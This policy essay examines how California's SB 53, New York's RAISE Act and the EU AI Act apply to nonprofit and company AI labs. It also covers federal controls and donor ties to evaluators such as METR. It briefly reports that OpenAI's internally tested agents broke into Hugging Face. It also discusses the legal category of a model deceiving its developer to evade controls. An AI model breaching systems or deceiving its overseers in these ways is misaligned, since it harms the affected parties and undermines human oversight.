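A founder can decide how much charity law or company law applies to a lab by choosing its legal form. That choice has less effect on how AI safety law applies, because the law's main tests are about the model and the developer's size. California's SB 53, reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers any "person" who trains a large enough model and exempts neither charities nor research institutes. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and the European Union has its AI Act. A donor-funded lab can still avoid most of the duties if it has no revenue or trains its models cheaply.

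### Coverage, duties and penalties

SB 53 has two tiers of developers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it.

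California's SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a short report when it releases a frontier model and to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days. Developers may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from large developers. SB 53 sets no penalty for a smaller developer that reports nothing, although California's Unfair Competition Law might provide one.

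The definition of an incident is narrow. Three of the four kinds require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so the duty to report probably depended on the fourth kind. OpenAI itself had to make the first judgement about whether it applied.

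New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with the same two thresholds. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, lists the main differences from California's law. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules, and penalties for repeat violations can reach $3 million. Privately held large developers must also name everyone who owns 5% or more of the company. OpenAI would have to name the Foundation and Microsoft, but a nonprofit lab has no owners, and the rule does not require it to name its donors.

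The EU AI Act has no revenue test. It places duties on anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market, and the European Commission's guidelines use about 10^23 training operations as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. Above 10^25 operations, the law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and its provider must test it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk because of its abilities or reach.

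| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing test | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | About 10^23 for basic duties, more than 10^25 for systemic risk |
| Revenue test for the full duties | More than $500 million | More than $500 million | None |
| Exemptions | None by legal form | Some academic work | Models solely for scientific research; partial exemption for open-source models |
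| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

For a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European penalty is $1.2 billion, 1,200 times the most California could seek for a single violation.

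### How the tests apply to three kinds of lab

OpenAI's company is clearly a large frontier developer under SB 53, and it has published a framework to comply with it. The OpenAI Foundation controls the company but trains no models, so it has no duties of its own under the law. This leaves a gap in one of SB 53's better provisions. The company must give employees who assess catastrophic risk an anonymous channel for reporting concerns, and it must share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter. Kolter and Christiano, the only Foundation directors who are independent of the company's board, have no right under SB 53 to see them. Kolter may receive them anyway, because the California memorandum lets him read the company's board papers.

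SB 53 also protects those employees from retaliation, but only if they report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a superior or colleague with power to act. The law would not cover passing information to an outside safety group, as OpenAI accused three dismissed researchers of doing.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) is a nonprofit that publishes its models. The largest of its Olmo 3 models, released in 2025, has 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and was trained on about 6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so this model took about 1.2 × 10^24 operations. That is a little over 1 percent of the American threshold, so neither state law applies. If Ai2 fine-tuned another developer's much larger model, it would probably still not be covered, because the SB 53 threshold is based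 on the computing power that the developer itself used.

The European law does cover a model of that size, because training it takes far more than 10^23 operations, but open-source developers get a partial exemption. They do not have to write the technical documentation that other providers owe regulators and customers, but they still need a copyright policy and must publish a summary of their training data. The exemption requires a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model, so a cautious institute that allowed only research use would lose it. The separate exemption for models made solely for scientific research is unlikely to cover a model that companies are free to build into products. Being a charity does not guarantee an exemption either, since EU product law can treat a charity's regular supply of goods as commercial activity.

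The law is weakest for a new lab with a large endowment and nothing to sell. Suppose a donor gives such a lab $2 billion. If it rented chips at $2 an hour, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, it would spend about $140 million to reach 10^26 operations. It could easily afford to train a frontier model, but with no revenue it would never count as a large developer. It would not have to publish a safety framework or summarise its risk assessments, and SB 53 would not fine it for breaking the few rules that do apply. If it trained the model with slightly fewer than 10^26 operations, no state duty would apply.

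The lab could avoid still more of these requirements by keeping its model private. SB 53 requires the public report only when a lab releases a model, and the European rules generally apply once a model reaches the market. A private model can still be dangerous. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on models that OpenAI was testing internally.

Whether the endowed lab has revenue under SB 53 depends partly on its legal form, because the law does not define "gross revenues". A charity's Form 990 counts gifts as revenue, so a charity that received $2 billion in 2026 might be a large developer in 2027 but not in 2028. A company that raised the same money by selling shares would have no revenue from the sale. The affiliate rule can also add revenue from a donor's other businesses. If Mark Zuckerberg legally controls Biohub, Meta's revenue would count towards Biohub's total, and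 Biohub would be a large developer if it had a big enough model.

### Kaplan's disclosure and the computing thresholds

Even labs that sell products may fall below the thresholds. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, wrote on December 4 that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic has since clarified that this includes the later stages of training, which California also counts.

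Most of those models are therefore not frontier models under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Anthropic itself is probably still a frontier developer, because one model above the threshold is enough, and a commenter on the LessWrong post infers that its largest models exceed it. But the main duties apply model by model. California does not require a public report for a Claude model below the threshold, and only "encourages" developers to report incidents with such models. The protection for employees is wider, covering warnings about any of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, whatever their size.

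The European threshold of 10^25 operations would cover many more of these models, because a model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. Kaplan's upper limit does not show how many of the smaller models fall below 10^25. Those models would face the heavier duties only if the Commission decided that they should.

Outsiders cannot easily check whether SB 53 applies to a lab, and California largely depends on labs to tell it. Kaplan says that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high, and SB 53 does not require developers to disclose their training compute.

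The state could fix this soon, because its Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to change the definitions so that they still describe the frontier and "well-resourced" developers. The department has to consider whether a lab could know in advance that the law would apply, and whether someone other than the lab could verify that it does. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that labs agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Anthropic's data show why that measure would be a poor substitute. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities.

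Anthropic would rather judge finished models by their abilities, their skill at evading monitoring, and how much AI contributed to building new systems. These measure danger better, but a lab cannot know the results before training, and outsiders could verify them only with access to the lab. A test based on yearly spending on AI development would be cruder but easier to apply. An auditor could check the spending, and the test would cover an endowed lab with no revenue while exempting an institute the size of Ai2. It would also keep working as training gets cheaper, as long as labs spend the savings on more research.

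### Why a law can reward a weaker safety framework

SB 53 requires large developers to have a framework that "describes how" they handle ten subjects, such as outside testing and cybersecurity, and penalises them for breaking it, but it does not specify how safe their models must be. A lab that promises outside experts will test every model breaks the law if it skips one, but it could lawfully skip them all if it had said only that it may ask for outside advice. The $1 million fine is small for OpenAI, but a finding that it broke the law would help anyone else suing it, so its lawyers have good reason to prefer vague promises.

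The campaign Not For Private Gain says that OpenAI has done something close to this. Since 2023 the company has had a Preparedness Framework, its own policy for deciding when a model is safe enough to develop and release. In May 2026 it published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and with the code of practice under the EU AI Act. The campaign compared the two:

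| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches critical ability in biology, hacking or AI research | OpenAI stops developing it further | No such commitment |
| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties on evaluations and on testing its safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Judging risks and safeguards | A named internal group is responsible | No such assignment |
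| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Mostly not covered |

After the Hugging Face incident, the lack of coverage of internal models looks like the most serious gap. It also seems at odds with SB 53, which requires a framework to address risks from internal use.

OpenAI does not appear to have answered the comparison directly, but its conduct supports a partial defence. It kept the Preparedness Framework in force and paused some training and testing when a model called Astra approached the critical level for hacking. On August 18 it promised to add new safeguards to the framework. Not For Private Gain replies that OpenAI had not revised the framework since April 2025, despite promising to review it every year, and had to improvise safeguards for Astra because the framework contained none for critical models.

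The older framework still has some legal weight. SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so a lab that advertised one policy and followed another could be liable. But the developer has a defence if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith, and disproving that would be much harder than showing that it skipped a test it had promised.

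OpenAI's pattern is not unique. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies were publishing fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that the frameworks had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits, or a clear statement of who decides. The institute also urged Anthropic to reverse part of the third version of its safety policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 companies with such policies, most of them written before any law required one. Competition may therefore explain some of the weakening, and SB 53 can't be the only cause.

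The argument for letting companies decide what goes in their safety frameworks is that they know more than regulators do. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before writing stricter rules, and notes that California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be. Some of the report's contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and Coefficient Giving. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, agrees that transparency is the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

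California's government now wants to go further. Four outside experts advised on its report, including Rob Reich, a critic of philanthropic power. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state's proposals would set minimum standards for every major developer, so a vague framework would no longer be enough. Licensed auditors would test models throughout development and send the state their unredacted findings. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that officials might assign the auditors instead of letting labs choose them. Rif Saurous, who works at the auditor METR, told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with labs.

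The report also proposes shortening the deadline for reporting incidents to 48 hours and letting officials order an immediate shutdown if they have compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, subject to later court review. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026) notes that none of this is binding without new legislation. Lawmakers return on December 7, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through. The effect on donor-funded labs will depend largely on which developers the new law counts as major. If it keeps the $500 million revenue test, an endowed lab could stay outside the auditing system too.

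### Federal tools and their legal force

Congress could override all the state laws, and the White House has urged it to do so (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). This now looks unlikely because Democrats won both houses in November 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, thinks a court challenge is the bigger risk. Congress has passed no equivalent of SB 53, so the federal government relies on voluntary agreements and powers it acquired for other purposes.

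| Federal tool | Can a lab refuse? | Which labs it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models up to 30 days before release, under an executive order of June 2026 | Yes, on paper | Makers of the most advanced models |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | Yes | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX |
| Export controls | No | Any American lab whose models foreigners can use |

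Under the accord, the six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the auditors are due to be hired before anyone has to settle what they should check. The accord provides no legal penalty for missing the deadline, but the Federal Trade Commission could still pursue a company for deceiving consumers if it falsely claimed in public to have kept its promise. No nonprofit lab signed, although the OpenAI Foundation controls a company that did.

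The June order states that it creates no licensing requirement. About ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company could not restore until July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice. That seems right, because a lab that has seen a rival lose its best products for 19 days will not treat a government request as optional.

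These tools can stop a release much faster than an attorney general could, and they work on labs of any legal form. They would do little about a nonprofit that had already published its model's weights, since nobody can recall the copies. Outsiders learn very little about how officials use them. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, reported that much of the process was confidential. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about it in early November. A state attorney general who asked why OpenAI delayed a model might learn that the reason was a private conversation with the White House.

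OpenAI has asked for firmer rules. Khan (2026) explains in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that in June the company proposed a federal framework that would turn recent state laws into national ones. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for "harmonized frameworks" and for public institutions that can evaluate models before release. A common federal standard would give companies less reason to write thin frameworks of their own, provided that it set minimum requirements instead of relying, as the states do, on each company's own text.

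### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The federal government is also a customer of AI labs, and what it wants can conflict with a lab's safety commitments. Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems.

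Courts have split over designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's parallel designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

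The government has a serious argument, because voters elect the officials who decide how to use force, and nobody outside Anthropic chose its founders or the trustees who appoint some of its directors. Any defence ministry would also worry about a supplier that could change or disable a system during a war. But that worry applies to nearly every company that updates its software remotely, while this dispute began over two particular limits on use. A lab with a public mission now has reason to expect that it may lose government business, and perhaps other customers, if it keeps such limits.

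The law protects the directors of a charity-controlled lab better than it does Anthropic's when keeping a safeguard could mean losing contracts. The mission-only rule bars OpenAI's directors from giving up a safeguard merely to avoid that loss, while Anthropic's may weigh the lost revenue. But OpenAI also has a Pentagon contract, and Not For Private Gain has asked whether the Foundation's safety committee reviewed it. OpenAI has not said publicly whether the committee did.

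California's SB 53 also excludes the federal government's lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If the secrecy terms of a Pentagon contract prevented a lab from reporting an incident, the contract would prevail. The EU AI Act likewise excludes AI that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

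### A government stake in the labs

OpenAI has proposed that AI companies each give the federal government 5% of their shares. Its own contribution would be worth about $42.6 billion. The case for the proposal is that the public would share directly in the profits of a technology that may replace many people's work, and that these gains would not depend on a foundation board's decisions about grants.

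The cost to the OpenAI Foundation depends on where the shares come from. If the company issued new ones, every shareholder's stake would shrink by a twentieth. Assuming the Foundation owns 22.3%, its stake would fall to about 21.2%, a loss of roughly $9.5 billion. If the Foundation supplied all the shares, it would lose the whole $42.6 billion, and Microsoft and the other investors would lose nothing. Not For Private Gain adds that this would give OpenAI an advantage over competitors whose investors did bear the cost.

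California's attorney general would have strong grounds to object to that second version. A transfer to the federal treasury with no condition on how officials spend the money would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's founding certificate, or with the Foundation's commitment in the memorandum to hold its charitable assets for the benefit of Californians. He might learn of the transfer late, though, because his notice rights do not cover ordinary shares.

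A stake would also change the government's interests as a regulator. If the government ordered OpenAI to withdraw a model and the company's value fell by a tenth, the government would lose about $4.3 billion on paper. Equal stakes in every large company would give officials no reason to favour one of them over another, but officials would still have a reason to favour those companies over everyone else. A nonprofit such as Ai2 has no shares to give, and its free models compete with the products that would determine the value of the government's holdings.

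## Overseeing donors who fund evaluators, research and policy

Several of the groups with the most experience testing frontier models are nonprofits that depend on donations. Their donors include people who made money from AI labs or expect to. One person can legally own part of a lab, pay the group that tests its models, and pay another group to advise lawmakers on regulating it. The SEC monitors the shares, the IRS and state attorneys general monitor the grants, and the Federal Election Commission monitors the campaign money, but no authority is responsible for comparing them. This gap matters more now that six companies have promised the White House to hire outside auditors.

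### One couple's money

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple behind the Good Ventures foundation and Coefficient Giving, are the best documented case, partly because they publish so much themselves. Besides the foundation's $10 billion, Moskovitz has about $11 billion of his own, according to Forbes India, and Tuna chairs Coefficient. Their money has reached two labs and several of the groups that examine labs:

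| Recipient | What it does | Sum | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's nonprofit | AI lab | $30 million in 2017, for no shares | The couple's foundation |
| Anthropic | AI lab | Part of a $124 million funding round in 2021, for shares | Moskovitz |
| Redwood Research | Studies how to control AI systems, and helped investigate the Hugging Face breach | $36.6 million in November 2025 | Coefficient |
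| Epoch AI | Measures AI progress and tests models | $22.7 million by October 2026 | Coefficient |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Supports reporting on AI | $3.7 million in two grants | Coefficient |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Campaigns for a halt to building superintelligent AI | $10 million in 2026 | Moskovitz |

The couple moved the Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in early 2025. Tuna told Forbes that they wanted to put any large return back into philanthropy and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest".

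Outsiders can only estimate the size of the stake. Forbes India put it at $500 million in mid-November 2025. Forbes later said it was at most 0.8% of Anthropic, which would have been worth over $7 billion in May 2026, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. The two estimates are hard to reconcile. If $500 million was 0.8% of Anthropic, the whole company was worth $62.5 billion, yet investors valued it at $380 billion three months later. The true share may be closer to 0.13%, or the $500 million may have been out of date. At the listing price, which valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, the stake would be worth roughly $2 billion to $12 billion.

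It is also unclear which nonprofit holds the shares. The New York Times, as quoted in Matrice Jacobine's *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026), reported that the couple's spokesman declined to name it. Moskovitz has written that the shares are "entirely in our foundation", which sounds like Good Ventures. Protos found that the foundation's latest tax return lists hundreds of publicly traded stocks by name but groups its private investments under general headings. Anthropic is now publicly traded, so the 2026 return will probably list the shares if Good Ventures still holds them at year's end. The public may not see that return until late 2027, though the couple could name the nonprofit now.

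### The charge against METR and the replies

In an essay on September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that frontier labs give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that employees have. Two days later, the Substack writer Kevin Bass accused METR of depending on Anthropic's success. Bass (2026) argued that the foundation Good Ventures pays for most of the AI safety field and that most of its portfolio is Anthropic shares, so METR cannot risk harming the company. He wrote that the same money pays for journalism about AI dangers, which creates demand for evaluators. He concluded that "the evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll" and asked Congress to investigate. The post had nearly 5 million views when Protos wrote about it.

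Moskovitz replied that he and Tuna get "no personal benefit" from the shares. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that the shares had not gone to Coefficient. METR says it has never accepted money from AI companies, though it uses a significant amount of free model access from them for its own research and engineering as well as for tests. It also refuses gifts made or directed by employees of frontier labs.

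Bass's claim about a payroll is wrong as stated, and the rest of the argument depends on links that nobody has confirmed. The list of supporters on METR's website names the Audacious Project (a funding initiative at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the British government's AI Security Institute and others, but not Good Ventures or Coefficient. Protos reported in a later article, *Amazon’s $190B Anthropic stake has links to SBF*, that METR gets support from both. The list is incomplete and includes pooled funds, which mix several donors' money, so both accounts could be partly right.

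Bass's claim about Good Ventures' portfolio could be true or badly exaggerated. If the foundation has about $9.5 billion in other assets and holds the whole stake, Anthropic shares would make up between a sixth and a little over half of its wealth at the listing price. Even at the higher figure, Good Ventures would still have several billion dollars if Anthropic failed, and Moskovitz has a separate fortune from Facebook.

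Moskovitz's giving doesn't look like an effort to protect the share price either. He told The New York Times that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down", and his $10 million gift to MIRI, described in *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), was about three times what the institute had raised in its whole winter campaign. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports a narrower accusation from Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US. She says Coefficient refuses to fund her group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. The MIRI gift doesn't fully answer her, because it came from Moskovitz, not Coefficient.

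Personal ties are a better reason for concern than the shares. Holden Karnofsky co-founded the organisation that became Coefficient, now works at Anthropic, and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it works in a research centre that also hosts lab staff. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw. The Stanford Review, a student publication hostile to this network, points out that Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who co-wrote the report on OpenAI's breach, used to work at Coefficient and is married to Paul Christiano. Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board two weeks after the report came out. The ties run to both Anthropic and OpenAI, which are rivals, so it is hard to see them as a scheme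 to help one. METR's policy is to disclose in each report any conflict it cannot remove, and facts like these belong there.

Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. These objections would hold even if there were no reason to suspect any donor. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal powers and the bank cannot ask them to leave. The agreement that Anthropic and METR announced in September lasts eight weeks and gives METR access to employees and internal transcripts. It will test METR's independence from Anthropic better than the OpenAI report did, because that report was about Anthropic's main competitor.

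### Scrutiny that rises and falls with share prices

METR announced $71 million of new commitments in the six months before September 2026, and its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) credits donors with letting it hire researchers from leading doctoral programmes. Much larger sums may follow. Nan Ransohoff, an executive at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff together have about $370 billion for charity, or around $37 billion a year if they give away a tenth annually. That annual figure could approach $100 billion if valuations double and donors give faster. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* concludes that the estimate would shrink just as quickly in a crash, when labs short of cash may need more oversight.

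Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. At the listing price the pledge was worth $112 billion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, which is about 14 times what Coefficient has directed since 2014. Its value moves a great deal:

| Date | Basis | Value of the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Private valuation of $380 billion | about $38 billion |
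| November 19, 2026 | Listing price, $83 a share | $112 billion |
| November 19, 2026 | First day's closing price, $97.17 | about $131 billion |
| November 25, 2026 | Closing price, $82.79 | about $112 billion |

IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B* gives the two most recent share prices. The pledge's paper value fell by about $19 billion in less than a week, more than twice the total Coefficient has ever given.

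The founders can also withdraw their pledges, which Anthropic's listing documents describe as revocable and "not legally binding obligations", according to UNN's *Anthropic founders received nearly $2 billion during a record IPO*. No attorney general could enforce the pledges, because charity law protects only money that a charity has already received.

The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund* reports that Anthropic's new public benefit fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. State charity officials therefore probably have no authority over the fund's shares, which were worth about $75 billion at the listing price. Anthropic itself set the rule that bars the fund from paying for lobbying or political gifts.

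Employees are also donors. Anthropic matches their gifts of equity, and about half of employees take part, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. Many cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Karnofsky has written that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of money for nonprofits that might review its safety claims, although Anthropic's own policy says reviewers should have no financial interest in the company. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual lab employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding. METR's present ban is stricter and came at a good time. Other evaluators have no obligation to copy it, and a group that turns down gifts from Anthropic's staff may lose researchers to one that accepts them.

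Depending on a donor can also cause harm years later. In July 2022 METR's predecessor accepted $1.25 million from the charity of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX collapsed four months later because he had stolen customers' money, and METR returned the gift in 2024.

### Political money on both sides

US law sets different rules on political activity and donor disclosure for three kinds of organisation. An ordinary charity may lobby a little but may not support candidates. A social welfare group, known as a 501(c)(4) after its section of the tax code, may lobby without limit and do some election work, and does not have to name its donors publicly. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates, but it must name its donors. When a 501(c)(4) gives money to a super PAC, the super PAC must name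 the group, but the group's own donors can stay anonymous.

Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that wants stricter AI rules, used this route. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calculated that the group had passed at least $5.5 million from unnamed donors to its super PACs. The group's only known donor was Anthropic, which gave its first $20 million on the condition that the money not be used to influence federal elections. The condition has limited practical effect, since Anthropic's gift can pay for staff and polling, which frees other donors' money for campaigns. Coefficient is Transformer's main funder, so the criticism is some evidence that the couple's money does not control what their grantees publish.

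Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes restrictive AI rules, names all of its donors, but it also funds Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) that doesn't name its donors. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave the super PAC $25 million in what OpenAI calls a personal capacity.

| | Public First network | Leading the Future network |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | More government oversight, and no federal law overriding the states | A light national standard in place of state laws |
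| Largest known donors | Anthropic, at least $40 million | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their firm, $50 million; the Brockmans, $25 million |
| Reported funds | $80 million | $125 million |
| Spent on the 2026 midterms | more than $63 million | at least $54 million |
| Candidates elected | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided |

Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) gives the figures for large donors, Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* gives the totals raised, and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the results. Leading the Future's higher success rate means little, because many of its candidates held safe seats. The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law. Public First spent $15 million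 supporting his unsuccessful run for Congress, and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing it.

Disclosure had a visible effect in that case. OpenAI's employees knew that Brockman had helped pay for the campaign against Bores, and they objected strongly. He then withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million. An anonymous donor to Public First Action would not have faced that pressure.

### Donor-paid staff in government

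Donors can also pay for the people who write policy. A 1970 federal law lets agencies borrow staff from universities and some nonprofits, which may keep paying their salaries. In 2022 Politico reported that Schmidt Futures, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's philanthropy, had indirectly paid two employees of the White House science office while Schmidt was investing in AI companies. In 2023 Politico described a similar arrangement with the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that placed fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies to work on AI. Horizon's main funder was Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy.

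Critics said the Horizon fellows drew attention to distant catastrophes and to licensing rules that would benefit established labs. Horizon said it chose fellows for their expertise and did not direct their work. Governments need the help because few experts will accept a civil service salary. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Berger said that government AI safety institutes had struggled to keep staff, and that researchers trained with philanthropic money could later work for regulators.

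Under the federal conflict-of-interest law, an official on loan from an outside organisation must stay out of matters that affect that organisation's finances, but the law does not cover the organisation's donors. The rule has little bearing on Horizon's fellows because Horizon has no stake in an AI lab that they could affect, though the donor behind Horizon may have a large one. When Politico wrote about Horizon, Moskovitz still held his Anthropic shares personally. He has since moved them to a nonprofit and can no longer profit from them personally, but a rise in Anthropic's value would still give him and his wife more to spend on their causes.

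### Investigating the donors

In July 2026 six Republican members of Congress asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign influence on AI policy. Their letter, published by Rep. Gooden's office (2026), relies mainly on reports by the Bitcoin Policy Institute. It concerns groups that oppose data centres and export controls, and above all Neville Roy Singham, a businessman living in China who funds left-wing organisations. The members do not mention Coefficient, METR or either political network. They want the department to check whether groups that campaign on AI should register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, a 1938 law covering people who act in the United States for a foreign principal.

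Secret campaigning for a hostile government is a proper subject for investigation, and the letter cites an OpenAI report about Chinese influence operations. But the members also ask about "any foreign-linked organizations", which could cover many groups. METR takes money from the British AI Security Institute and has a contract with the European Union's AI Office. Taking a foreign gift does not by itself make anyone a foreign agent, but an investigator who wanted to make trouble for METR could start with these ties.

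Congress has often used its investigative powers against nonprofits. ICNL (2025), a centre that studies nonprofit law, notes that a House committee called the American Civil Liberties Union a Communist front in 1938, and that another investigated large foundations for "subversive" activities in 1953. It counted at least 43 congressional investigations of nonprofits in 2023–2024 and at least 85 in 2025–2026. Their targets included universities, environmental groups, Palestinian rights groups and funders. Congress mostly used letters, which nonprofits may ignore. ICNL found only eight subpoenas, one of them to an environmental organisation that teaches judges about climate change. Even an investigation that ends without a finding can take up months of a small nonprofit's time and damage its reputation. The chairs of most House committees can issue subpoenas on their own, and ICNL proposes requiring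 a committee vote or the agreement of the other party's senior member.

AI safety groups have reason to worry that a government hostile to their donors' ideas may look for legal faults in the donors. According to Protos, an official account of the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, has posted that effective altruism is at odds with Americanism. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most cost-effective ways to do good, is influential among AI safety donors. The risk comes from both parties. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that after the Democrats' victory in November, Senator Ed Markey said technology executives "are going to need to plant new forests" for the coming subpoenas. A committee chair who can question Brockman about Leading the Future can just as easily question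 Moskovitz about Coefficient.

### Remedies and freedom of association

The US Supreme Court has limited how far a government may look into private groups. In 1958 it stopped Alabama from obtaining the membership list of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, because members would have faced reprisals. In 2021 it struck down a California rule that made every charity give the attorney general the names of its largest donors. The state had seldom used the names it collected from tens of thousands of charities, and had accidentally put many of them online. But since 1976 the court has generally upheld laws that make campaign donors identify themselves, because voters have an interest in knowing who is trying to persuade them.

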